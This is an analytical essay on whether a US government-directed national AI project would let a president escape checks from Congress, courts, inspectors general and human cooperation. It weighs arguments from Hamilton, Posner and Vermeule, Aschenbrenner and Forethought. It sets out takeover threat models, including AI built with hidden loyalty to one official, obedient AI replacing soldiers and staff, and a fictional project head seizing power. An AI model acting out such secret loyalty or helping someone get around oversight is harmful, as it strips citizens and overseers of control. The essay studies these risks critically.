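# Presidential control of a national AI project and the checks that could fail

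## What a fused national AI project is, and what limits the executive

A fused national AI project is an arrangement in which a government and its frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, develop and use the strongest systems together, with officials able to direct the work. In the United States those officials answer to the president. No such project existed there in December 2026, though government and labs had moved closer through purchase contracts, early access to unreleased models and an attempt to coerce one company. In September 2026 six firms also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Constitutional checks are powers that let one body stop, delay, expose or undo what another does. The worry is that a fused project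 would give an unusually strong tool to the executive, the branch that many of those checks exist to restrain.

As of December 2026, the best AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the leading labs' code. The US military used the lab Anthropic's model Claude during its raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was using a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best human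 experts in the fields that matter for governing, intelligence or war. Current models reach that level only in some areas.

### Four questions about control

Any arrangement between a government and an AI lab can be described by who owns the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it), who sets the research goals, who may use the strongest systems, and who can veto a particular use. This list is close to the one in the Cairo Review, which covers custody, release authority, access and decision rights. Arguments about the state and AI tend to focus instead on "nationalisation", a word that suggests seizing a company. But control doesn't require ownership. A company may have custody of the weights on its own machines while an official holds command authority, the recognised right to decide what the system does, so a president could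 control a project without owning any of it.

An ordinary government contract gives the government access to a company's AI but changes little else. In July 2025 a Pentagon office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The office wanted AI agents for a range of missions, according to MeriTalk. The companies kept their weights and their research plans, and the Pentagon became one large customer among many. The point of dispute was a company's power to veto some uses of its models. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon had originally agreed to those terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt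 "any lawful use" language instead.

Labs keep the formal veto when they give the government early access to their models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models count, based on their cyber capabilities, and the order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence. The administration settled the framework with the companies in August but chose not to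 publish it, so it's hard to judge from outside how the scheme works. Fortune (2026) reported that even much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

The government has also gone further in practice than its written rules. In mid-2026 it directed a temporary restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, reportedly after Amazon's cloud business warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. According to The Cairo Review, the lab, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision together, and it remained unclear who had the authority to hold a model back. Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected them to provide early access, even though the order described it as voluntary.

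The government can openly take away a company's veto by compelling it to work. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to lift the contract limits. Otherwise the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make firms accept and prioritise defence contracts. Axios reported Hegseth's position that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. That position has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic. But much depends on what the government compels, and Rozenshtein separates two possible demands. If officials want the same model on new contract terms, the company loses its veto but keeps the rest of its control. If they want it to retrain Claude without the refusals built into the model, they are also setting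 a research goal. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat of compulsion by the Friday in favour of the supply-chain designation, so neither demand was tested that week.

In a single centralised project, nearly all control moves to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, places this at the extreme end of a spectrum, where the state brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, into one project under its direct control. Private labs might still formally exist. She points out that the government could shut them out without nationalising them by monopolising the computing power needed for frontier training, though it is disputed whether this is feasible without Congress or the courts. Officials would set the goals and decide who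 gets access. She proposes giving the veto to a board, with legal authority from Congress, that would approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for the systems. Without such a law, whoever runs the project would presumably hold the veto.

Rival labs, which provide some restraint, would disappear too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and that competition pushes companies to sell their best models widely. Without competitors, one small group could more easily keep exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. A single project could adopt rules to make up for this, but they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. The paper concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance, with heavy warnings about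 uncertainty. Its narrower point about rivals looks sound whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

### The "Manhattan Project" for AI and its softer alternative

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Most of Congress approved its funding without knowing what the money was for. The comparison with AI gained official standing in November 2024, when the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of economic relations with China. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members voted for the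 report as a whole.

The recommendation is more modest than its name suggests. Congress would give the executive funds and broad authority for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the top priority grade in the defence supply system, so that suppliers fill those orders first. These procurement tools don't settle who would own the weights, who could use the result or who could forbid a use, and presidential control depends on those questions.

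Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the idea before the commission did. His June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the government would end up running a single AGI project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, base their "US National Project" scenario on his account and on writing by Amodei. In this scenario, the government races to develop advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher think this would allow central safeguards and reduce the spread of dangerous systems, but they rate the risk of authoritarian or otherwise harmful lock-in as high, compared with a middling risk if private labs continue under light regulation. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour an international halt, and are not based on measurement.

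By 2026 the argument was no longer only about China policy. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* described calls for government control of AI as the latest in a series that comes with every technological revolution. In October, Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the technology was too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objected that the nuclear analogy misguides AI policy.

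Most of what has happened fits what The Cairo Review calls soft nationalisation. The government first uses reports and tests to learn what the labs are doing. It then attaches conditions to training and release, and later draws the labs into classified work and military supply. The labs stay private but come to resemble defence contractors. The government would seize them outright only in a crisis or if the milder steps failed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and space launch, and similarly forecasts that governments will eventually control the strategic uses and leave the underlying science alone.

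The softer form restrains a president more in that a private lab still has shareholders, lawyers and other customers, and can refuse in public, as Anthropic did. But a formal takeover would raise questions of compensation and constitutional law that are hard to settle quietly, whereas soft control can grow through a series of improvised crisis decisions without Congress or a court ever having to take a position.

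### The executive branch and five checks on it

The US Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes laws and approves spending. The courts decide disputes about what the law requires. The executive branch carries out the law and is by far the largest of the three. It includes the president and the White House staff, departments such as Defense and Justice, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, with about two million civilian employees and more than a million active-duty troops. The president commands the military, appoints the top officials and can dismiss most of them. A company that refuses to allow a particular use of its model limits the executive from outside this system. If fusion removes that obstacle, the remaining checks come from the Constitution, statutes and government custom.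 Five of them provide much of the restraint in ordinary times, and each depends on a resource that can run short.

Congress can limit the executive through appropriations, the laws that fix how much an agency may spend and for what purpose. Nobody may draw on the Treasury without one. Congress grants much of this money a year at a time, so agencies have to keep asking for more, and legislators use these requests to attach conditions or to refuse. An official who knowingly and wilfully spends beyond an appropriation commits a crime. The White House order on early access applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". This check works as long as a project needs money that it can't get elsewhere.

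Congress can check the executive through legislation and hearings, but both need time above all. Both houses must pass the same bill to forbid a use of AI or to put a board over a national project. The president may veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a law that binds a sitting president usually needs either the president's signature or many votes from the president's own party. Removal from office is harder still, since the House must first impeach and two-thirds of the Senate must then convict. Hearings are quicker. A committee can summon officials and demand documents, though it has to know roughly what to ask for. Congress had passed little legislation on military AI by early 2026, and Rozenshtein blames the Anthropic quarrel on this gap, arguing that the company would have had much less reason to write its own rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance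 into a contract if statutory ones had existed.

Courts can declare an executive act unlawful and order officials to stop, sometimes within days, but only if they have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case. Rozenshtein expected that a company under a compulsory order would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Judges can't open a case themselves, so somebody with a concrete injury has to bring one, on a question that the law lets a court decide. A lab that the government coerces can sue, but a willing lab has no complaint, and people who never learn that an agency used an AI system against them can't show an injury. The White House order doesn't help them either, because under a standard clause it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Judges also rely on the executive to carry out their rulings.

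Inspectors general are officials inside federal agencies who, under a 1978 law, audit spending, investigate misconduct and report to both the agency head and Congress. They have a right to agency records but cannot order anyone to stop what they are doing, so their influence depends on what legislators, prosecutors or the agency head do with their findings. This check can fail if the inspector never sees the relevant records or if nobody with power to act sees the report.

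The remaining check, and the least formal, is human cooperation. A president acts through other people, who can advise against a plan, slow it down or refuse to carry it out. Lawyers can warn that a plan is illegal, and military officers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign because they thought part of an NSA surveillance programme was unlawful, and President George W. Bush changed the programme. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, so strengthening this check is not always better. It works only when the president needs the person who objects. For now that includes engineers at the labs, and The Cairo Review lists an employee revolt against defence work among the events that would lead policymakers to seek stronger tools.

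## The argument that the project would free the president from those limits

The checks described above work because a president needs things that other people can withhold, such as money, legal approval and willing staff. The worry about a fused project is that it would give a president substitutes for them. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The project's AI systems are far stronger than anything available outside it.
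2. The right to direct those systems belongs to the president or a few subordinates.
3. Congress, the courts and inspectors general lack the control over money, the information, the jurisdiction or the time that they would need to intervene.
4. The systems obey whoever commands them, and they replace people whose cooperation the president used to need.
5. Rivals inside the executive, such as military commanders and agency heads, can't hold out.

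If all five hold, a president could ignore a statute or a court order and nobody would be in a position to prevent it.

Most of this argument comes from three works with different starting points. The most general is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that if AI surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, a very small group, perhaps one person, could seize power even in an established democracy. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could staff institutions with AI that is openly loyal to them, developers could build hidden loyalties into AI that others deploy, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. The warning covers company executives and generals as well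 as heads of state, and it concerns AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) considers only the presidency and describes five ways AI could increase the president's power. AI-driven crises could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated enforcement could let agencies pursue every violation, rather than only those they have the staff to handle. Government messages tailored to each citizen could drown out other voices. Military AI could act too quickly and secretly for Congress to follow. Automated officials could apply the president's preferences in every agency. Rozenshtein thinks all five are possible with the tools of 2025 or of the next few years.

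*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for racing assumes the winner gains a decisive military advantage over other states. But then the few people who control the system would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that the assumption is true, and they say other states could keep rough parity if progress were gradual. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage over other states but sees no danger at home.

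The step from foreign to domestic power is weaker than it looks, though, because a more powerful weapon adds little at home unless it's also more obedient than soldiers are. The US armed forces already outgun every other body in the country, and presidents still can't use them against Congress. In AXRP's *46*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says this is because American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

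### Three conclusions with different requirements

People often use the same warning for three different outcomes. In the mildest, the president stays within the law but gets more done with the powers it already grants. For instance, an agency might find every expired visa where it used to find a few. Congress can still change the law, and courts can still block its misuse.

The checks could also weaken gradually. Congress, the courts and inspectors would keep their formal powers but learn the facts late or never, so those powers would stop making much difference. Rozenshtein warns of this outcome, a constitutional autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code".

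An executive coup is an unlawful seizure of power by someone who already heads the government. Davidson describes it as a usually gradual process in which the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no real check remains. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that observers widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Leaders have done this without AI by keeping enough human supporters. The table covers a coup that relies on the project's systems instead.

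| Premise | Stronger but lawful presidency | Gradual loss of checks | Executive coup through the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far stronger AI than outsiders have | Not needed | Not needed | Helps |
| President directs the systems | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Congress, courts and inspectors can't intervene | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Obedient AI replaces people | Not needed | Helps | Needed |
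| Rivals inside the executive give way | Not needed | Helps | Needed |

None of the three strictly needs the capability gap. Checks can weaken without one, because Congress could have the same models as an agency and still not know what the agency did with its own. Davidson thinks that military AI loyal to the president could be enough by itself for a coup. In that scenario the president never needs brilliant AI advice, "because the strategy was just quite obvious". He finds it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough, and he expects that its main use would be to work out how to get loyal systems deployed.

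The argument about obedience depends on how good the AI is, not on how much better it is than everyone else's. An AI good enough to replace a soldier or an official can do so even if five other companies have AI at the same level. Evidence that the labs are about equally advanced therefore answers the argument about exclusive access but not the one about obedience.

### The case for a large capability gap

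The gap in AI capability matters because it makes most of the other premises easier to satisfy. A president with much better AI for hacking, legal analysis and planning would have an advantage in any dispute with Congress or a reluctant agency. The other side's use of AI would offset that advantage only if it could get comparable systems.

Forethought expects access to the strongest AI systems to narrow in two ways. The number of frontier projects could fall as costs rise, as one lab pulls ahead through automated research, or as a government merges the labs. Within each project, fewer people could have access. Developers would keep dangerous capabilities from the public and perhaps from most of their staff, while a chief executive or head of state could demand an exception. Human researchers would no longer need access once AI does the research.

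Restricted release is already happening. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. The following month OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber limits, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts the company judged higher-risk got an even more restrictive version. Users of the same model can therefore have access to quite different capabilities, and a government that obtains the model without the limits has access to the most.

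The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models in that unrestricted state. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models improved quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish an earlier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that the AI Security Institute thought would take people about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

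The December test had no security team trying to stop the intruder, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both would matter in a real contest between parts of a government, where the target would have defenders. The test also ran with safeguards disabled, which matters less here than it does for ordinary users because a presidential project would presumably disable them too. Results on real software and hardware are more modest. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of those rated elite.

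Automated research could widen any lead. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Forethought notes that labs use models internally for months before releasing them. If research accelerates sharply, the hidden gap between a lab's internal and released models would grow much larger over the same few months. But faster research helps every lab that has good AI, so one lab pulls away only if it automates research well before the others and they can't catch up.

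### The case against it

No company has a clear lead so far. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had described Google's latest model as closer to the frontier than at any time since February. The ranking also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI first in mathematics but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 points to 164.

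Leads in hacking have also been short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that a rival lab's model had reached a similar level within weeks of the Mythos Preview result.

Outsiders also have open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The best of these are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model six or seven months ahead can handle tasks about two and a half times as long. The newest models have beaten the trend, so the gap may be larger.

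A factor of two or three is a real advantage but far from total superiority, and hacking is one of the fields where AI is strongest. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Davidson suspects that AI will become good at strategic planning, probably the most useful skill in a struggle with Congress, later than at coding or mathematics because it's harder to give a model clear feedback on planning.

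The British test makes the near tie less comforting. In Lee's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only four points apart on the general index, at 162 and 166, yet in the test Sol never got in and Astra always did. One test can't establish a rule, but it does suggest that a small average lead can decide a particular contest completely. An opponent one generation behind may be much worse off than the index implies.

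On the public evidence, the premise is false as of December 2026. At least two American companies have comparable systems, a third is close, and no official has exclusive use of any of them. Benchmarks of released models don't cover unreleased ones, so a lab could have a temporary internal lead without outsiders knowing.

### What a single project would change

Merging the leading American labs would immediately create a gap between the best model and the next best one available to others, even without any technical progress. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete, a congressional committee or a newspaper that can't get the best model can buy one nearly as good. After a merger, the next best would be Chinese open-weight models, which are half a year behind in cybersecurity. Americans could still run them on their own machines, but a committee that handles secrets might well hesitate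 to do so.

The gap might then grow. Forethought thinks that centralisation could give a project a lead of many years, partly because the government could pool computing power. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, so whoever controls the computers has an advantage even over people with the same model. A lead of many years seems less certain, because a project without competitors may slow down and, as Katzke and Futerman stress, foreign spies could steal the weights. However, theft would narrow the gap with China, not the gap between the president and Congress.

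Outsiders would also find it harder to check the project's work. One company's AI can now help to examine another's. With a single project, only its own staff and systems would have the expertise to look for hidden loyalties, and those systems might be compromised. The army and the civilian agencies would depend on one supplier. Forethought acknowledges that centralisation could reduce the pressure to race, free more effort for safety and protect the weights better, but still advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary.

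Fusion alone does not lead to any of this. If the labs work under government direction but stay separate and keep selling to other customers, the near tie remains. Davidson points out that an AI company has exclusive access to its own systems by default, but a head of state would have to intervene "in quite a substantial way" to get such access. That intervention would give people a chance to notice and object.

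Even a very large gap in AI capability wouldn't disable every check. A judge can issue an order without a better model than the president's, and Congress can refuse money without any AI. Superior AI matters where the outcome depends on persuasion, hacking or planning, or where overseers need to understand what the project has done. The effect of an order or a budget vote depends mainly on whether people and machines comply.

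### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional project called Prometheus. In 2030 the US government puts frontier development and computing power under a single authority and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it with very broad powers. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. Later systems are secretly loyal to him, and no outside organisation is advanced enough to detect this. The armed forces adopt these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves uses them to take power.

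Reeves, the project's head, usurps power, and the president loses office. The capability gap and the obedience are both present, but they serve Reeves instead of the president. The president has the legal right to direct the project throughout, but that right proves worthless because Reeves controls how the systems are built. A president who wants a powerful project therefore has a selfish reason to want checks on whoever runs it.

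In two of the other scenarios, a head of state abuses power. In one, the president and a few senior officials keep the strongest cyber capabilities to themselves, and the president turns them against the country's own forces after the legislature opposes him. In the other, a leader with personal access to the project's AI comes to dominate elections and finally dissolves the legislature. Such scenarios can show that their premises are consistent, but not that they are likely. Each assumes the leader has exclusive access, which in reality engineers, security staff and agency heads would have to allow.

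## The case for strong presidential control

Someone would have to direct a fused project's strongest systems. Defenders of presidential control argue that it is safer to give this job to an elected official who answers for the results than to a committee or a company. Some add that the law was never the main restraint on presidents. The defenders' oldest argument dates from before the Constitution took effect.

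### One person to blame

Alexander Hamilton published *The Federalist 70* in March 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. Some people wanted an executive who could act only with the consent of a council. Hamilton's first premise was that a country needs an energetic executive, as much to administer the laws steadily and protect property and liberty as to repel foreign attack. His second was that energy depends on unity, because one person acts with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group, and every extra member weakens these qualities.

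Hamilton also argued that a republic is safe if its executive depends on the people and answers to them. When several people are in charge, they can blame each other until voters no longer know who made a bad decision. New York's governor shared the power to make appointments with a council, and when scandalous appointments came to light, each side blamed the other. A small council is also easy for an "artful leader" to capture, and its members have more influence together than any of them has alone. Hamilton concluded that a single executive is more effective and easier to watch.

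This applies directly to proposals, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's, for a board that must approve the project's training runs. The board could slow the president down in an emergency, and the president could blame it afterwards. The improvised restriction on Fable 5 had the fault Hamilton described, because it was unclear who had the authority to impose it.

But Hamilton objected to a divided executive, not to checks from outside it. He wanted a numerous legislature, where he thought quick decisions were "oftener an evil than a benefit". His essay therefore supports a single commander whom Congress can still restrain. His argument is harder to apply to secret work, because he counts secrecy among the advantages of a single executive but relies on the public to discover misconduct. He thought it wise to give the British king a council because the king answered to nobody and his councillors could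 answer for their advice, and a president who had escaped every check would be in much the same position.

### Losing a race or botching a crisis

Aschenbrenner applies the argument about speed to AI in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war, and that the crucial choices will have to be made quickly and on ambiguous evidence. In his example, tests give unclear signs that the next system may go wrong, and a three-month delay would allow more checking. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He concludes that such trade-offs require a serious chain of command. A defender of single command would add that several bodies, each with a veto, might fail to decide at all.

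Unified control could make it easier to slow down as well as to move fast. Aschenbrenner points out that a country with a lead may want to use some of it for safety, which competing labs could do only by coordinating. A president in command of a single project could order a pause.

His historical evidence is weaker. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and in 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard thought that officials had delayed the project by at least a year. The committee was slow, but it was part of the executive branch, which the president already headed. The trouble was inattention, and a single commander can be inattentive too.

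In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) also stress speed. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and they want work on secure facilities to begin at once. Yet they want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for that, because a US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

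Critics reply that quick decisions can be quick mistakes. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, argues that concentrated executive power has made the United States increasingly prone to "forever wars". Presidents also have plenty of speed already. When American and Israeli aircraft began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Congress learned of it from a video the president had posted, according to Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?*

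Shared power does not always cause paralysis, either. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, recalls that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation during the financial crisis of September 2008. Congress argued and then acted. A defender of strong presidential control can fairly answer that Congress might not have weeks to argue in an AI emergency. That is a good reason to let one person give urgent orders, though Congress could still review them afterwards.

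### Politics in place of statutes

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule offer a different defence in their book *The Executive Unbound*. Hamilton explained why one person should command, and they explain what stops that person from going too far. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress and the courts lack the information and speed to control the executive, in ordinary times as well as in crises.
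2. Presidents need public support, because they want re-election, a good place in history, and money and authority from Congress.
3. Voters can't observe a president's motives directly, so a well-meaning president earns their trust by accepting limits.
4. Politics and public opinion therefore restrain presidents more than statutes do.

In *The Credible Executive*, Vermeule and Posner (2007) suggest ways a president might accept such limits, such as independent commissions or bipartisan appointments. These steps would hinder a bad president but barely affect a well-meaning one, so accepting them helps voters judge the president's intentions. In *Presidential Leadership & the Separation of Powers*, Posner (2016) argues that a president has to lead the country, a party and the executive branch at once, and that conflicts between these roles heavily constrain presidential power.

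The book's claim is more modest than its title suggests. According to Law & Liberty, Posner and Vermeule expect politics and public opinion to "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse". Early in Donald Trump's first term, Posner wrote in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed* that reading the book as a defence of unlimited power was a caricature. He noted that Congress had voluntarily handed over most of the new powers and could still take them back.

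There is recent evidence for this kind of restraint. Reason describes how market losses made Trump retreat from his most aggressive tariffs in 2025. In January 2026, about 1,500 soldiers were ready to join a federal operation in Minneapolis, but the administration drew back after immigration officers shot and killed a second US citizen and public anger grew. However, the tariffs and the shooting were visible to people outside the government, while most of an AI project's work would happen inside guarded data centres.

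Elections are also infrequent compared with the pace of AI progress. Americans elect a president every four years and a new House every two. At the doubling rate that the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold between congressional elections. A second-term president, as Trump is now, can't run again, so his remaining incentives to answer to voters are his party's prospects and his legacy.

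Even a well-timed election is an imprecise check, because each voter has one vote to cast on everything a president has done. Huq notes that the economy usually matters most to voters. In India, the government jailed and tortured opponents during the emergency of 1975–77, but forced sterilisation dominated the election that followed. The ruling party lost but was soon back in power.

Voters also can't punish what they don't know about. Posner and Vermeule expected whistleblowers to find an audience easily, but Huq replies that prosecution and professional ruin deter most of them. Scrutiny can also push an abuse out of sight. As critics looked harder at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, detention shifted to Bagram in Afghanistan, where few people were watching. A commander who controls the information can also release only the facts that favour the project.

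The premise about trust may be the weakest. As Huq points out, the model predicts that well-meaning presidents will bind themselves and bad ones mostly won't, so it mostly restrains the presidents who need it least. He also asks why presidents would want public trust. In Posner and Vermeule's account, it helps them get money and legal authority from Congress. If so, political restraint depends on legal limits that still bind, and an AI project that let a president do without new money or authority would make public trust less valuable.

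Parties may also fail to restrain a president. In *Trump's Constitutional Dictatorship*, Danner (2026) argues that Trump silenced Congress by destroying the careers of Republicans who opposed him. The Republicans who now speak up are mainly those who are retiring or have already lost their primaries.

Defenders have a good answer to much of this, which is that the alternative, restraining presidents by law, is also weak. Posner observes that the statutes Congress passed to restrain presidents after Watergate eroded, and he expects any new ones to do the same. Some of the evidence comes from Reason, even though it is hostile to presidential power. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has needed the president's signature or a veto-proof majority to end a declared emergency. Eight of Trump's ten first-term vetoes blocked attempts to reverse his own actions. But the law does sometimes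 bind presidents. In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs.

A second rejoinder is that critics exaggerate the danger. *Tyrannophobia* (Posner and Vermeule 2009) argues that dictatorship has never been likely in the United States and that an irrational fear of it has blocked needed reforms. The historical record is reassuring about presidents who depended on millions of soldiers and officials, but it is weak evidence about a president who doesn't depend on them.

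### Presidents or chief executives

Aschenbrenner defends government control by comparing it with private control, the likely alternative. He assumes that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and that somebody will have the final say over it. If the labs stay private, that person could be a chief executive who faces few internal controls and possibly has enough power to overthrow the government. The state has courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have held up for centuries. He writes that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. He concludes that only the government's chain of command has a good enough record to be trusted with superintelligence.

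He wants checks on the president. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would function. He is surely right that democracies should control their strongest weapons. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and the country doesn't deal with that risk by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

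In a footnote, he writes that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. This is a problem for his argument, because the same technology could also make a president more dangerous by replacing the officers and officials whose refusals make the government's chain of command trustworthy.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the president would still face elections, courts and Congress, while a chief executive would face only a board. That is a fair argument against one all-powerful company, but a weaker one against several competing companies that the government can all regulate.

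### Rejecting the choice

Some opponents of concentrated power want neither a presidential project nor a corporate monopoly. Their argument became urgent in June 2026, when politicians from opposite sides proposed public stakes in the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI firms hand over half their stock to a public fund, which would get voting rights and seats on their boards (Fortune, 2026). According to Truth on the Market's *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, Trump announced on 10 June that his administration was also exploring stakes.

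Adam Thierer had attacked such plans two days earlier in his essay for the R Street Institute. He argues that innovation depends on many firms trying different things, that political control replaces those experiments with lobbying, and that the United States would then lose the strength it needs against China. He concludes that government should rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead of ownership or central direction. He also shows that government can control a company while owning little of it, since the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

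Most of Thierer's examples come from ordinary industries such as steel, airlines and broadcasting. They are good evidence about favouritism and stagnation, but they don't show who should command a system that works as a weapon. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* partly answers this by pointing out that the government keeps the designs of bombers and submarines secret although much of their supply chain is private and open. It might likewise protect military uses of AI without controlling the whole industry.

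Thierer's point about speech also counts against Posner and Vermeule, because public opinion can restrain a president only if people can learn and argue through channels the president doesn't control. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech advocate, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

### How much help a president needs

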